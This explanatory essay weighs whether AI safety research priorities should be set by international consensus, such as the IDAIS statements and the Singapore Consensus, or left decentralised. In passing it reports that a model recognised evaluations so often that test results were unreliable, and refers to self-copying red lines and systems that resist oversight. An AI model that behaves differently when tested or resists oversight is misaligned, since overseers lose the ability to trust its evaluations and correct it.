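# Should AI safety research priorities be set by international consensus or left decentralized?

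## What has been agreed, by whom, and with what force?

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems reliable, secure and controllable, rather than more capable. A researcher might test whether a chatbot can help a novice make a pathogen, or build software that monitors an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little human oversight) and stops it when something goes wrong. The field has no central authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide what their own safety teams study. Philanthropic foundations decide which universities and non-profits to support. Some governments run institutes with their own research agendas, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Individual researchers also choose their own problems, though usually ones that someone will fund.

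Under decentralised priority-setting, each laboratory, funder, institute and researcher chooses what to work on, with no shared list. The alternative is a consensus agenda, a list of research priorities that a group of experts has jointly endorsed. Everyone can still make their own decisions, using the list as a common reference. A foundation officer choosing between two good proposals, a ministry drafting a call for grants or a student looking for a thesis topic can consult it. Supporters hope that this will steer effort towards neglected problems. Sceptics worry about crowding out, in which one line of research loses money, people or attention because another has found favour. They worry most about heterodox approaches, which most of the field's funders and senior researchers do not favour.

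Two sets of documents have made this a practical question. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of senior scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, has produced five joint statements since 2023. The Singapore Consensus, a much longer report on research priorities, came out in May 2025, and a revised version followed in July 2026.

### The five IDAIS statements

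Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs. Much of what the signatories have written concerns governance: registration of the most capable models, independent audits, and "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Their requests about research are shorter.

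At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the signatories called on leading AI developers to commit at least one third of their AI research and development spending to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories also wanted a global network of dedicated research institutions. They did not define safety spending, set a date, or propose anyone to check the accounts. They named broad aims, such as robustness against attackers and sufficient human control, but did not choose between research problems, so their proposal would set a minimum for safety spending without changing who picks the topics.

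In March 2024, the Beijing signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* repeated the one-third request, this time applying it explicitly to the AI research budgets of both developers and government funders. They also called for modest measures to support collaboration (visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and workshops) and for investment in methods of testing whether a system is about to cross a red line.

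IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), produced in Venice that September, made a more ambitious proposal for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so it tends to be underfunded. The funds were meant to fill that gap by paying for foundational safety research and for verification, which here means techniques that let a state check a developer's safety claims, and perhaps one day another state's, without exposing secrets. Possible methods include audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. To keep the research independent, scientists around the world would do it, with money from a wide range of governments and philanthropists. The signatories wanted the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending, a vaguer target than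 the third they had asked for earlier. They did not say who would choose the projects.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI systems. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the meeting's statement, lists three calls. Two concern governance, asking for safety assurance from developers and red lines that outsiders can verify. The third is for investment in research on "safe-by-design" AI, meaning systems built to be safe from the start rather than given protections later. Neither the newsletter nor the organisers' own summary gives a spending figure. But the signatories did back a particular way of building AI, which is closer to choosing between research approaches than anything in the Oxford text.

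Nine months later the subject had changed again. The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was about people using AI to attack others. The signatories warned that actors with minimal technical capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, with biological misuse not far behind, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) recounts. The declaration itself, which appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has the most specific research requests of the series:

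- Governments should fund sustained research to strengthen the safeguards that developers build against biological misuse.
- Developers and researchers should improve the filtering of hazardous biological knowledge out of training data, measure how well it works at production scale, and release open-source versions. The signatories saw this as one of the few protections available for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.
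- The leading AI countries should each develop the capacity to evaluate models for cyberattack abilities and for biological "uplift", the extra help that a model gives to a would-be attacker.

The signatories set the condition that scientists should organise research on biological defences so that it does not advance offensive capabilities as a by-product. They did not set a minimum level of spending.

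Over two and a half years, the signatories stopped giving a figure and became more specific about content, but none of the five statements is a research agenda in the ordinary sense. A laboratory head could agree with all of the London text and still not know what to do about, say, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model).

### How the Singapore Consensus is made

The Singapore Consensus is meant to be that kind of agenda, and it builds on the International AI Safety Report, an earlier and larger government-backed review of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks. Bengio chairs the review. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, the International AI Safety Report (2026), with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.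 Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date. The Singapore drafters count 33 government backers in 2025 and 29 in 2026. They describe their report as an "agenda-focused complement" that uses the review to ask what research should come next.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a consultation draft by a committee of eight, three of whom were founders of IDAIS. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report and thirteen existing frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK institute and the US standards agency NIST. Its first job was to merge the lists of priorities that the decentralised field had already written.

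The committee then sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented, in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds to keep the points of broad consensus. The final report is dated 8 May.

"Consensus" has a fairly loose meaning here. The drafters describe rounds of comment but mention no vote and no threshold of support that a topic had to reach. They list the contributors by name and note that each gave views as an individual, not on behalf of an employer. A reader can therefore tell that about a hundred people took part, but not how many of them would put any given topic near the top of their own list. The drafters also say they tried to be inclusive about the topics researchers suggested. That is a sensible way to get a hundred people to accept a document, but it makes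 it harder to leave topics out.

The second round worked in much the same way. It again brought together more than 100 people, from 13 countries, on 18 and 19 May 2026. The revised report, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), followed in July. The steering committee had grown to fourteen members and now included all four IDAIS founders.

### What the two editions cover

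The 2025 drafters sorted research into three areas based on the engineering principle of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster.

**Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes benchmarks (standardised tests), audits, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also includes infrastructure that would let an outside auditor examine a model thoroughly without putting the developer's intellectual property at risk.

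**Development** follows the usual steps of safety engineering. Researchers look for ways to specify what a system should do, design it to do that, and verify that it does.

**Control** covers monitoring a system once it is in use and intervening when it misbehaves. The distinction between control and development is not always clear. For example, a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons can count as either, depending on whether it is considered part of the system.

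In 2026 the drafters added a fourth area, **societal resilience**, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop. Its topics include faster repair of vulnerable software, screening of commercial DNA orders, shared reporting of incidents, and ways to identify AI agents so that investigators can trace their actions. The drafters said they added it because misuse and malfunctions had grown over the year and prevention efforts were plainly not enough. The 2025 edition had already covered resilience research in a subsection under control.

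Other changes came from what researchers had learned between editions. The 2025 edition had a separate heading for metrology, the science of precise and repeatable measurement. The 2026 edition drops that heading and gives some of the space to a new difficulty, models that can detect when they are being tested. Even a precise benchmark can mislead if a model behaves differently under test. The 2026 edition cites Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the results could not count as reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

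The 2026 edition also comes with a companion report on AI agents, which is mainly a guide to managing risk and only secondarily a list of things to study. It arranges current practice from leading developers under ten principles, such as "least privilege" (an agent gets only the access it needs for its task) and "interruptibility" (people can stop it). Some of these principles already have workable tools. For others, especially where many agents interact, the drafters say that the research is still under way.

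Both editions cover only general-purpose AI, so they exclude research on self-driving cars. They also exclude research on AI policy, such as work on liability law or on how states might negotiate an AI treaty, however urgent it may be. The 2025 drafters acknowledged that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety. The policy exclusion is somewhat harder to maintain in 2026, since the companion report reviews governance frameworks in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

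### What force the documents have

None of these documents is binding. Individuals signed the IDAIS statements, and the governments and companies they addressed were free to ignore their requests. Developers made no spending commitment at Oxford, so one that spends a twentieth of its research budget on safety is not breaking a promise.

The organisers rely on access to decision-makers for influence. Participants presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and the Venice statement to a group of policymakers that included a former president of Ireland. The research non-profit FAR.AI quoted Zhang in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) as saying after Venice that many governments, including China's, had used the results and statements as references in forming policy. This is weak evidence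 of the statements' influence, because Zhang is one of the founders and the quotation does not name a policy.

The Singapore drafters have become more open about wanting to influence funding. In 2025 they hoped to encourage conversations between scientists and policymakers, and the Singapore Conference on AI's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, referred to finding research areas "broadly agreed to be valuable". In 2026 they wrote that the meeting's purpose was to drive public and private investment in safety research, and that they hope the consensus can inform research funding. In the same edition they insist that it is a scientific consensus and not a policy document, but they follow this with a note that rearranges the research topics under seven headings for policymakers, from cyber misuse to loss of control. No funder is obliged to act on the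 drafters' hopes.

A funder willing to follow the report would find no order of importance in the 2025 edition, whose sections follow the life of an AI system from assessment to monitoring. The 2026 edition goes part of the way towards a ranking. It calls three groups of priorities critical in light of the past year: preventing and withstanding misuse, safety for open-weight models, and evaluation and control of systems that resist oversight. It does not rank the three, which together include topics from all four areas of the report. Some of the most useful guidance is in the notes for policymakers. On child sexual abuse material and fake nude images, for instance, the notes describe the science as comparatively mature and the real obstacles as standards, adoption and safeguards that users can strip out. A funder could reasonably conclude that work on those obstacles is needed more than another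 detection method.

Neither edition allocates money to a topic or assigns a topic to a particular laboratory, institute or country. A foundation that wanted to follow the 2026 edition would learn that safeguards for open-weight models and tests that models cannot recognize as tests are both urgent. It would still have to decide how to split its money between them and whom to fund.

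## What would international agreement on priorities achieve?

An agreed list of priorities can help spread research more evenly across topics, but it does very little to increase funding. Supporters of a shared agenda often argue both that the world spends too little on AI safety research and that it spends the money badly, with several teams working on one topic while nobody works on another.

### Underfunding and duplication

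Suppose five countries can each fund a safety research project that costs 10, and each finished project is worth 4 to every country because they can all use the results. Each project yields 20 in total, so all five are worth doing. But a country that funds one alone gets only 4 back and loses 6.

This is true however many of the other countries pay. If *k* of them pay, a country that doesn't pay receives 4*k*. If it also pays, it ends up with 4(*k* + 1) − 10, which is 4*k* − 6. Paying therefore always leaves it 6 worse off. If every government reasons this way, nobody pays and each country ends up with 0, when each could have had 10 (five projects worth 4 each, minus the 10 it paid).

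Economists call this free-riding, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply it to companies as well as countries. A company bears the whole cost of a safety measure but can't capture all of the benefit. Some safety research still pays for itself, because a developer that makes its AI agents more reliable will probably sell more of them. The shortfall in research should be worst for work that has no customer, such as methods for checking another state's claims about its models.

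Publishing a list changes none of these numbers. The five governments already know that the research is worth doing. What they lack is a commitment, such as a promise by each to pay if the others do, or a pooled fund into which each puts 2 towards a single project and gets 4 back. The global funds that the IDAIS signatories proposed in Venice would be an arrangement of this kind. (The text that Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed after the meeting set the funds' eventual target at a third of AI research and development, which is firmer than the "significant fraction" in the organisers' version.)

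The project could still be funded without an agreement if one country valued it at 12 instead of 4. That country would pay the 10 by itself, and the other four would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues note that great powers may be in this position on AI safety, though they add that powers acting separately may also drive each other into a race. The United States is the obvious candidate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against 15% for China. So a few large funders might close much of the gap without a worldwide consensus, if they wanted to.

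Duplication is different because institutes can avoid it without making a sacrifice, as long as they know what others are working on. Suppose two research institutes can each work on one topic. One topic is worth 10, the other is worth 6, and a second team on the same topic adds nothing. If both institutes pick the topic worth 10, the total is 10, but if they split up, it is 16. An institute that learns the other is already working on the more valuable topic therefore adds 6 by moving and 0 by staying.

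A non-binding list of research priorities can help if it shows who is working on each topic. A list that shows only how important each topic is could increase duplication, because institutes would all see the same topic at the top. The Singapore Consensus describes research topics in detail but does not list the teams and funding behind each one.

Funders also seem to lack such a register for research on AI and cybersecurity. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper based on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries, reports that there is no shared map of what is funded in this area and that funders described coordinating ad hoc. The Forum plans a research roadmap that funders and researchers would agree on together, so some of the people setting priorities would also control funding. That is closer to what the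 two institutes need than a list written by researchers alone.

### Which research could rivals share?

The Singapore drafters also argue that rivals can go beyond a common list of priorities and share research in "areas of mutual interest", where competitors gain by sharing because the work gives little competitive edge. They take the idea from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). That paper is mostly about what could go wrong with such cooperation, even though it comes from people who favour these dialogues. Its 22 authors include Bengio and two people from the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS.

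Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

AI safety research is often harder to separate from secrets. Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint work could advance harmful capabilities everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could expose sensitive information, since studying how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. A partner could also act maliciously, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. The researchers then assess four kinds of research against these risks.

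**Verification mechanisms** check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Confirming a claim the developer has already made is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. But the checking itself carries risks, because inspectors in a data centre may learn about its hardware and security, and a partner that helps build the mechanism might leave itself a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these mechanisms in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

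**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices, including safety frameworks and incident-reporting standards. They mostly codify what all parties already know, so cooperating on them would leak little. Politics is the bigger problem, because states and companies have a record of shaping international standards to their own advantage.

**Infrastructure** means shared tools and computing power for safety research. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and a collaborator could tamper with the cluster. Some software carries much less risk, including the testing frameworks that the British and Singaporean institutes have released.

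**Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers often need techniques that draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use them to improve its own systems. Tests of cyberattack or weapons-related abilities may involve national secrets, though tests for false or biased answers usually don't.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are more suitable for cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on those two. They base this on expert judgement about each area, not on measurement. They don't assess the specific benefits of cooperating in each area, so "suitable" means comparatively safe to share, not comparatively useful.

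The Singapore drafters have stretched this result somewhat. Their 2026 edition cites the paper for a list of promising areas that includes risk evaluations, but the paper places those among the harder areas. Much of the misuse research that the drafters call critical also depends on testing models for cyber and biological abilities, where sharing is most sensitive. Laboratories in rival countries can agree that this research is urgent and still be unable to do it together.

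Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which parties work jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue common goals in parallel. Following a shared list of priorities requires only coordination. Nobody has to give a rival access to a laboratory, which avoids most of the risks of collaboration but also gives up some of the gains.

### How good is the aviation comparison?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* compares areas of mutual interest to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Part of the comparison holds up well, because a crash can frighten passengers away from every manufacturer's planes, and a serious AI accident could turn the public against developers that had nothing to do with it.

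But a safer aeroplane is rarely a strategic threat, while a technique that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this safety-capability entanglement. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can improve both safety and performance. A company that shares such a technique may be giving away part of its product.

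Aviation also has regulators that require incident reports and official investigators who publish their findings. Similar arrangements for AI are only beginning. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong said that what is currently known about the safety of the most advanced models comes from their developers, and that existing rules may not require serious near misses to be reported. Countries joining the pilot would first agree on categories of incident and what information to exchange.

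A month earlier, Singapore's foreign minister had raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He also wanted an international body to set technical standards, citing the agencies that oversee telecommunications and nuclear energy. Singapore's government, which hosts the Consensus, is thus still asking for the kind of institutions that aviation already has.

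By the drafters' own account, Boeing and Airbus share information and standards. That supports a common form for AI incident reports, which Bucknall and colleagues count among the protocols, more than it supports a common research agenda. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a comparison with aviation that fits research better. At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, Teo argued that authorities set the safe separation distance on a runway only after extensive research, testing and simulation, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Somebody has to do the equivalent work for AI before there is a good standard to agree on.

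### A common vocabulary and a show of agreement

Some of the claimed benefits don't require joint research. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the 2025 Consensus as a common language for international collaboration and a research roadmap for governments, particularly in Southeast Asia. They also expect it to encourage universities to take up safety research. The officials are promoting their own country's project, and they don't name a government that has used it in any of these ways.

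The claim is still plausible, because a small ministry with no AI researchers would surely rather read one merged list than the thirteen frameworks behind it. But it may not want a list of safety research at all. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A government worried mainly about its lack of skills and computing power may find the Singapore list well made and still spend its money elsewhere.

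Being seen to agree also has some value. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the Consensus, told Davies, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that Paris had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". The Singapore conference corrected that impression about researchers, but the experts there couldn't sign for the governments that had refused in Paris.

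Scientists have sometimes persuaded governments to act. Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West met from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and later agreements, in which states eventually made the commitments themselves.

The United States and China built separate international AI groups in the summer of 2026. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, by the end of its June summit. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is to have its headquarters in Shanghai. Singapore was invited to join the Chinese body, and in September its government told parliament that ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional bloc, had no common position on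 either initiative, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026).

But later that month the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Researchers in the two countries were already working together, without waiting for their governments or for an agreed list of priorities. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers had no foreign co-author. The political split is a much greater obstacle to a pooled fund, which needs governments to commit money, than to a document that individual scientists endorse.

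### Can companies agree without breaking the law?

Companies also face a legal difficulty. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, when their leaders publicly backed a slowdown in AI development. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

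Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

The lawsuit is about the pace of development, and its argument would be hard to apply to a published list of research topics. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus gave their views as individuals, and the list doesn't restrict anyone's products. Companies' legal position would be less certain if they used the list to divide up research among themselves, or agreed to hold back a model until a shared test was ready. Even a weak lawsuit may make company lawyers wary of letting safety staff talk to competitors.

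### Has any money moved?

No public funding call, joint project or institute programme is known to cite the Singapore Consensus as a reason for its choice of topics. The closest example is the Paris Peace Forum's white paper, which devotes a page to the cyber misuse priorities in the Consensus's 2026 edition and builds on them in planning its own roadmap. The white paper awards no funding, though the roadmap might eventually direct some.

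Funders have also pooled money by other routes. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries in its first round. The Forum calls the project the first pooled international fund of its kind. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, and other backers included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund is a small working example of the commitment that the five countries needed, and competing companies joined it. The sums are modest compared with the problem. The Forum estimates that for every $400 invested in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security research.

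Other funders have drawn on the work of particular research organisations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* credits three recent papers as its inspiration, including one from Google DeepMind and a programme thesis from the British research agency ARIA.

A grant programme can resemble the Consensus without having been influenced by it. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offered up to S$1.2 million per project and included a theme on controlling AI agents, with alignment and safety as a sub-theme, but AI Singapore announced it on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the conference met. The Singapore government has since signed agreements on safety testing with Microsoft (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*) and Anthropic (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI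 models for safety*). Both agreements overlap with the Consensus, but governments were testing models before anyone drafted it.

It is too early to judge the 2026 edition by its effect on grants. One American philanthropy told the Paris Peace Forum that it takes five months at best to go from a call for proposals to paying out the money. By December 2026, the new edition had been public for about five months and the 2025 edition for nineteen.

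## What can be lost when researchers agree on priorities?

If a shared list of priorities starts to redirect funding, some of that money will come from work that the drafters didn't think of or didn't rate highly. How much this matters depends on how good the drafters' judgement is and how widely the field would have explored without the list. Philosophers of science were debating such questions long before anyone worked on AI safety. Their arguments apply to the Singapore Consensus and IDAIS only by extension.

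### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic case against planning research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares science to a giant jigsaw puzzle that a team must finish as fast as possible. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, hardly any of them will fit together. If each helper gets a complete duplicate set, the team does little better than its best member. The team works well only when everyone sits around the same puzzle, because each time someone fits a piece, the others can see which step has become possible. If a supervisor told every helper where to look, the team would rely on the supervisor's judgement instead of the helpers' own.

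In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised the British government on funding universities, worried that fashion was deciding academic appointments and leaving important subjects neglected. It asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list subjects that deserved preference. Polanyi, then professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, helped compile the chemistry list but thought it so vague and trivial that he refused to support it at his own university. A year later the Society sent universities a circular that singled out seven recommendations for new schools of research. The chemists had recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester ever brought this to Polanyi's notice.

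The Royal Society's list closely resembles the Singapore Consensus, since eminent scientists drew up both as advice with no money attached. The Royal Society's list failed because universities ignored it. That is a reason to doubt that such lists steer research at all, but it is not an example of one doing damage.

Polanyi's argument also doesn't fit AI safety well. He excluded industrial and government laboratories, where much of the field's work happens, and he accepted that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. He thought it impossible to steer science towards practical ends because nobody can foresee its uses. When he and Bertrand Russell appeared together on the BBC in January 1945, they couldn't think of a technical use for relativity, and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Taken at full strength, his view would be an objection to having a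 field of AI safety research at all, since the field exists to serve a practical purpose. His jigsaw analogy also depends on researchers seeing one another's results, which they can't do when a company keeps its safety results private.

Polanyi wanted grants to follow scientific opinion rather than favor heterodox approaches. He accepted that keeping out cranks this way would sometimes suppress original work.

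### How many people should work on the second-best idea?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) gives a better argument for unorthodox work. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray crystallography is more likely to work than guessing and building models, so every chemist sensibly chooses crystallography. But the hundredth crystallographer adds very little, and might add a lot by being the first to build models instead.

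An example using one of Kitcher's formulas illustrates how much can be lost. Suppose 100 researchers can each work on one of two approaches. With *n* people working on it, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) and approach B with probability 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)). A team of any given size is twice as likely to succeed with A as with B, but on either approach each added person helps less than the one before. The hundredth person on A raises its chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points, while the first person on B raises B's chance by about 1.5 points.

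The chance that at least one approach succeeds depends on how the researchers divide up and on whether the two approaches tend to fail together:

| Researchers on A / B | Only one approach can work | Outcomes are independent | B works only where A would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

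With a 70/30 split, A's chance of success is 0.58 and B's is 0.23. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is about 0.42 × 0.77, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.68. If B works only in cases where A would have worked anyway, the effort spent on B is wasted and the community is slightly worse off than if it had never split. Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, which simplifies the algebra but is also the most favourable case for splitting. A funder should therefore ask both whether an unusual project is likely to work and whether it could work if the mainstream approach fails.

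The exact split matters less. Moving just ten people to B achieves half of the gain in the independent case, and any split between 50/50 and 80/20 gives a success rate of at least 0.67. A planner who knew only roughly how promising each approach was could still do better than putting everyone on A.

Even without a planner, all 100 researchers will end up on A if each one joins the approach that is more likely to work. Decentralised priority-setting allows researchers to spread out but doesn't give them a reason to do so.

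Kitcher suggests that ambition might lead some researchers to choose B. If success earns a prize that each member of the successful team is equally likely to win, each researcher has about a 0.6% chance of the prize when everyone works on A, whereas the first to switch to B has about a 1.5% chance. People keep leaving A until switching no longer improves their chances. With these numbers, that happens when 72 work on A and 28 on B, so researchers pursuing their own interests end up close to the best possible split. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) similarly explains the practice of rewarding only the first discoverer as a way to spread resources efficiently across research programmes.

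One problem with relying on this defence, as Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty versus Replicability*, is that it assumes findings replicate, while the reward system discourages anyone from checking. That would be a serious gap in AI safety, where a second team's confirmation that a safeguard works may matter as much as the first team's claim.

The other is that some approaches need a critical mass. Kitcher also considers approaches on which progress is slow at first and speeds up once enough people have joined. Suppose A and B each need 30 people to reach their full chances of success, 0.6 and 0.3. A lone defector from A now has only about a 0.1% chance of the prize, so everyone stays put. Switching becomes worthwhile only if at least eight people move together. Kitcher was thinking of laboratory heads who take their graduate students with them, but a foundation that funded a whole team would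 have the same effect.

### Can researchers listen to each other too much?

Sharing results can also narrow a field. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman imagines four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. They initially put the chance that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it, while the two sceptics keep working on the old treatment, which teaches them nothing about the new one. Both tests come out slightly badly, which had a 16% chance of happening. After all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance that the new treatment is better at only 46%, so they all work on the old treatment and nobody discovers the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the bad results, they would still have put the chance at about 56% and tested the new treatment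 again.

Zollman then simulated small groups with different patterns of communication. Researchers in a ring, who heard only from their two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from each other, but they took much longer.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found the benefit in only a small part of that range. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to under two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from the ring. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference, the ring always found the right answer and the fully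 connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20.

Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues prefer other remedies, such as having some researchers keep testing both options or requiring more evidence before anyone considers a question settled. They don't dispute that a community needs a period in which people try different things. AI safety could be in the narrow range where Zollman's effect occurs, because some approaches have only a handful of researchers and nobody can test them on the future systems they are meant for. But that is a guess, and a weak reason to keep safety researchers from reading each other's work.

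A consensus document mostly spreads opinions rather than data, so a different model fits it better. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) describes people who take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Each person hears the earlier announcements but can't see anyone else's marbles. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but three people before you have said "red". The first must have drawn mostly red, which at least cancels out your own evidence, and the other two announcements make red seem more likely. So you say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if the bag holds more blue. Economists call this an information cascade. Cascades also occur in laboratory experiments, although some people stick with their own evidence, which helps those who come later.

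A hundred names on an agenda may represent far fewer than a hundred independent judgements. The Singapore drafters sent participants a draft before asking for comments. Although this was an efficient way to write the document, it was poorly suited to finding out what each person would have put first. They could have asked everyone for a private ranking before sharing the draft and published the spread of answers.

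Coordination does not have to reduce variety. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) reviews the ways that modellers have found to keep several approaches alive for long enough. These include stubbornness, confirmation bias and even ignoring colleagues from marginalised groups, and Wu and O'Connor reject a number of them as impractical or unethical. One of the three they consider promising is for funding bodies to coordinate research topics. Coordination is useful here because whoever tries an unlikely option bears the cost while everybody shares the result, which is also why the five countries' safety projects went unfunded. The signatories to a shared agenda could agree to support variety, for example by setting aside a tenth of the money for approaches that most of them doubted.

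### Complaints from inside AI safety

People in AI safety have made similar arguments about their own field. They criticize the field at large, not consensus agendas, and the habits they object to developed while every laboratory and funder chose its own priorities.

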